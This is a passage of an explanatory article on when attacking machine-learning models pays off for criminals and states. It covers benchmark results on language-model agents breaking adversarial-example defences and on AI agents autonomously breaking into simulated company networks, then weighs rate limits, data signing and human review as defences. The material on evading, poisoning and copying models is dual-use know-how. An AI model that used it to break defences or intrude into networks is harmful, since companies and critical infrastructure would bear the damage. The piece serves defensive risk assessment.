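| Copy of Proofpoint's spam filter, used to evade it | Reported to the company; other checks still worked | None needed |
| Deepfaked faces used to defraud a Chinese tax office | Existing tools could have prevented it | Fingerprints, registration in person |
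| Microsoft's alleged copying of Google's search results | None | None needed |
| Sound played to fool a voice-recognition login | Research setting; needs a known room; existing tools could stop it | Calls accepted only from registered phones |

The tax fraud is the clearest case of criminals making money. They made about $77 million, so even an expensive attack would have been worthwhile. Stronger identity checks would have made the face-recognition model less important, even if nobody had improved it.

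The selection is biased because Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay. Their argument implies that attackers will prefer these cheap attacks. The eight cases are useful for testing whether a sophisticated attack makes economic sense, but not for estimating how often attackers choose one.

Raff and colleagues think robust models are most useful in two situations. In the first, a company ships its model to customers, who can take the product apart and study it at leisure. Antivirus software is the main example, since an attacker can buy a copy. In the second, someone has already stolen the model or its data. They also recommend that banks, governments, government suppliers, and companies whose models go into other companies' products assess their models and make the riskiest ones more robust.

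The later version of the paper, from a 2025 conference, keeps the same formulas but adds that its ratings apply to an average company, and that an attack that is impractical against most companies may be a realistic concern for a particular one.

### Why today's cheapest route may not stay cheapest

A comparison of the effort each route takes can go out of date, because developing an attack often takes a lot of work but copying a working one takes little. The people who attacked Cylance's detector rediscovered a method that researchers had used against spam filters in 2005. The top two teams in the phishing contest likewise beat a score they could already see on the leaderboard.

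Other routes can also get more expensive. If better passwords and staff training raise the cost of the crude trick from 500 to 3,500, the trick loses the attacker 500 on average, and an optimised attack that costs 6,000 becomes the better choice. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security and the accuracy of their models, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort. They therefore want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, even where they advise against paying for it now.

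A state may value a disrupted power grid or a misled military system far above any sum a criminal could steal, and its staff may face little risk of arrest. In the example, a gain of more than 17,000 makes the optimised attack the better choice at its original cost of 9,000. A state can also pay for several routes at once. It may try every route that is worth more than zero, or keep a backdoor ready for a crisis that may never come.

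But even a state with a large budget has no reason to compute gradients if a stolen password would get the same result. Attacking the model would have to bring some further benefit, such as a longer delay before the victim notices or an error that looks like an accident. According to ITPro, the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on UK infrastructure in the next two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. This forecast covers cyberattacks in general and doesn't imply that those states will target predictive models.

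### Have AI agents made expertise cheap?

Much of the cost of an optimised attack is an expert's time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this work. It used 51 working implementations of image-classifier defences from research code, plus 24 versions rewritten as simple course exercises. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, which it had to alter within a fixed limit. It broke the defence if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

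| Agent | Exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added the last two rows in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a few months after reporting the others. The share of research defences that the best single agent could break rose from 21% to 30% between the two versions. Success on the exercises poorly predicted success on real research code, which is often long, untidy and badly documented. In the first version, no agent broke any of the 16 defences that used an outdated software library.

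Attacking with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 per defence, or roughly $4 for each research defence it broke. OpenAI's o1 cost $3.74 per defence but broke only three of the 51, or about $64 for each one it broke. A human expert would charge far more, although these figures exclude the researchers' work in building an agent for this task. General-purpose coding agents had broken none of the defences.

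These scores are from 2025 models, so they probably understate what agents can do now. But even a perfect score would apply only to an attacker who already has the defence's code and can run it freely. The agents can replace an attacker's expertise but not their access, so someone who can't submit inputs to a company's model gains little from an agent that can design them.

### Have agents made access cheap too?

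An intruder in a company's network may be able to copy a model's parameters, alter its training data or edit its outputs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI agents can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete the attack on a network called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

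A newer version of the same model finished it in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a second network, which no model had done before. Both networks were small and had nobody defending them, and the agent started with access to the network.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median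 costs of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

These costs are tiny compared with the possible gain from many attacks, but AISI's test left out several obstacles. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic protection but no security staff or other response to an intrusion, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most companies' networks, it was also small and used no cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

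Safeguards offer less protection if attackers can use open models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A long run on one of AISI's networks cost an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. But neither open model finished the 32-step attack, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so cheaper runs don't necessarily make a successful intrusion cheaper. A month later, *Sovereign by necessity?* concluded that closed models were no longer the only ones that could autonomously break into weakly defended company networks.

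Other evidence suggests that the expected penalty can still be high. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests published in June, agents left warning signs and missed possible ways in, and their results varied widely between runs. The paper calls them "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". The December results weaken that conclusion for the newest models, at least on AISI's network, but don't show whether those models could avoid human defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* also cites an NCSC assessment from March that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

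ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Either attackers are using AI more, or victims are reporting it more often. The article doesn't say how many of these attacks involved predictive models.

### What a cheap intruder would do with a model

Cheaper intrusion doesn't necessarily make attacks on models more common, because an intruder may be able to change the result directly. Suppose that breaking in costs 500 and succeeds with probability 0.6. If the intruder can then edit the model's output and gain 10,000, the route is worth 5,500. If they instead steal the parameters, spend another 1,000 on an optimised attack and succeed with probability 0.8, the combined route is worth

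0.6 × 0.8 × 10,000 − 500 − 0.6 × 1,000 = 3,700.

The intruder loses 1,800 by fooling the model instead of editing its output. They would choose to fool the model only if the expected penalty for editing the output were at least 3,000 higher per successful intrusion. This could happen if the company keeps good records of every edit but can't tell a fooled model from an ordinary mistake.

Stolen parameters can also remain useful after the company expels the intruder and changes every password, because it may keep using the same model. The thief can then prepare attacks from outside without breaking in again. Altered training data could likewise affect a model long after the intruder has left. AI agents have made it easier to become a strong attacker, both by supplying expertise and by making intrusion easier. Whether they have made sabotaging the model the easiest route to the goal depends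 on how much easier they have made the alternatives.

### Limits, delays and accounts

A company can make attacks harder without changing its model. The simplest measure is a rate limit, which restricts how many inputs each account can submit in a given period. With a limit of 100 queries a day, a 328-query attack like RayS takes four days, and using 10,000 queries to copy a model takes 100 days. An AI agent can't shorten these times, because the company sets the limit.

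An attacker with ten accounts can copy the model in ten days, so a rate limit protects the model only to the extent that accounts are hard to open. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a physical security key. They also advise companies to learn how customers normally behave, so that they can spot unusual use. For example, someone in France who translates between many pairs of languages, none of them French, may be copying the service. These measures annoy some honest customers, and they don't stop a transfer attack that never queries the target.

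Delayed feedback slows an attack most when each query depends on the previous answer. In the label-only attack on the linear model, the attacker needs 11 such queries to find the decision boundary. If answers take a day, this stage takes 11 days instead of a few seconds. The attacker can then send the remaining 801 queries together, so the whole attack takes 12 days. A limit of 100 queries a day would extend it to about 20 days. Attacks on neural networks usually have many more stages that depend on earlier answers, so a delay should slow them more.

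Some systems must respond quickly, such as those that approve card payments within seconds or make a car react immediately to a sign. A company can still delay the information that helps an attacker most, such as the reason for refusing an application.

Delays work better if the model changes before the attacker finishes. Raff and colleagues suggest, for example, retraining it every three months, so an attack prepared on the old version may fail on the new one. The benefit depends on how much the two versions differ.

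### Knowing where data came from

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from and who has changed it. Raff and colleagues propose that a company digitally sign each example together with its label. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the example or the label. Before training, the company checks the signatures and discards any example whose signature doesn't match.

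Signing the data stops an intruder who can edit stored data but doesn't have the key. It doesn't stop someone who publishes a poisoned web page before the company collects it, since the company would sign the poisoned version. It also doesn't stop a dishonest labeller, but giving each example to several labellers makes sabotage harder. A dated record lets the company go back to data from before the attack.

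Raff and colleagues also recommend keeping an archive of trusted data on a computer with no network connection. An intruder would then need physical access to corrupt the archive. The main drawback is inconvenience, so this is one of the more worthwhile defenses for a company whose data rarely changes.

### More than one sensor, and more than one judge

Redundant sensors measure the same thing in different ways, so an attacker has to fool more than one. A car could compare its camera images with a map of known stop signs, and a grid operator could compare two weather services. Suppose the optimised attack in the first example costs 1,000 and succeeds against one sensor with probability 0.8. If the attacker must fool two sensors independently, at 1,000 each, the probability of success falls to 0.64 and the attack's value falls from 7,000 to 4,400.

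The sensors have to fail independently for this to work. Two cameras that run the same model may both misread the same sticker. The company must also decide what happens when the sensors disagree. If a car stops whenever they disagree, a saboteur who only wants to block the road needs to fool just one sensor.

Human review adds a judge that an attacker can't query thousands of times or copy onto their own computer. It works best for decisions that are rare, expensive and not urgent, such as a large payment or an unusual maintenance order. But reviewers may never see mistakes the model makes with high confidence, as with the phishing detector. Attackers can also flood reviewers with suspicious inputs.

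Raff and colleagues therefore recommend random checks as well, like those that would have helped in the phishing study. The checks also estimate the share of inputs that are attacks, which is the most important number in their formula. If 1,000 checks find no attacks, the true share is probably below 0.3%. A robust replacement for a model that is 95% accurate would then be worthwhile only if it lowered accuracy by less than about 0.3 percentage points, or 2.8 points if a successful attack cost ten times as much as an ordinary mistake. The estimate covers only the period that the reviewers sampled. A company that fears one very expensive attack can't rely on it, because a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss a single bad input among a million.
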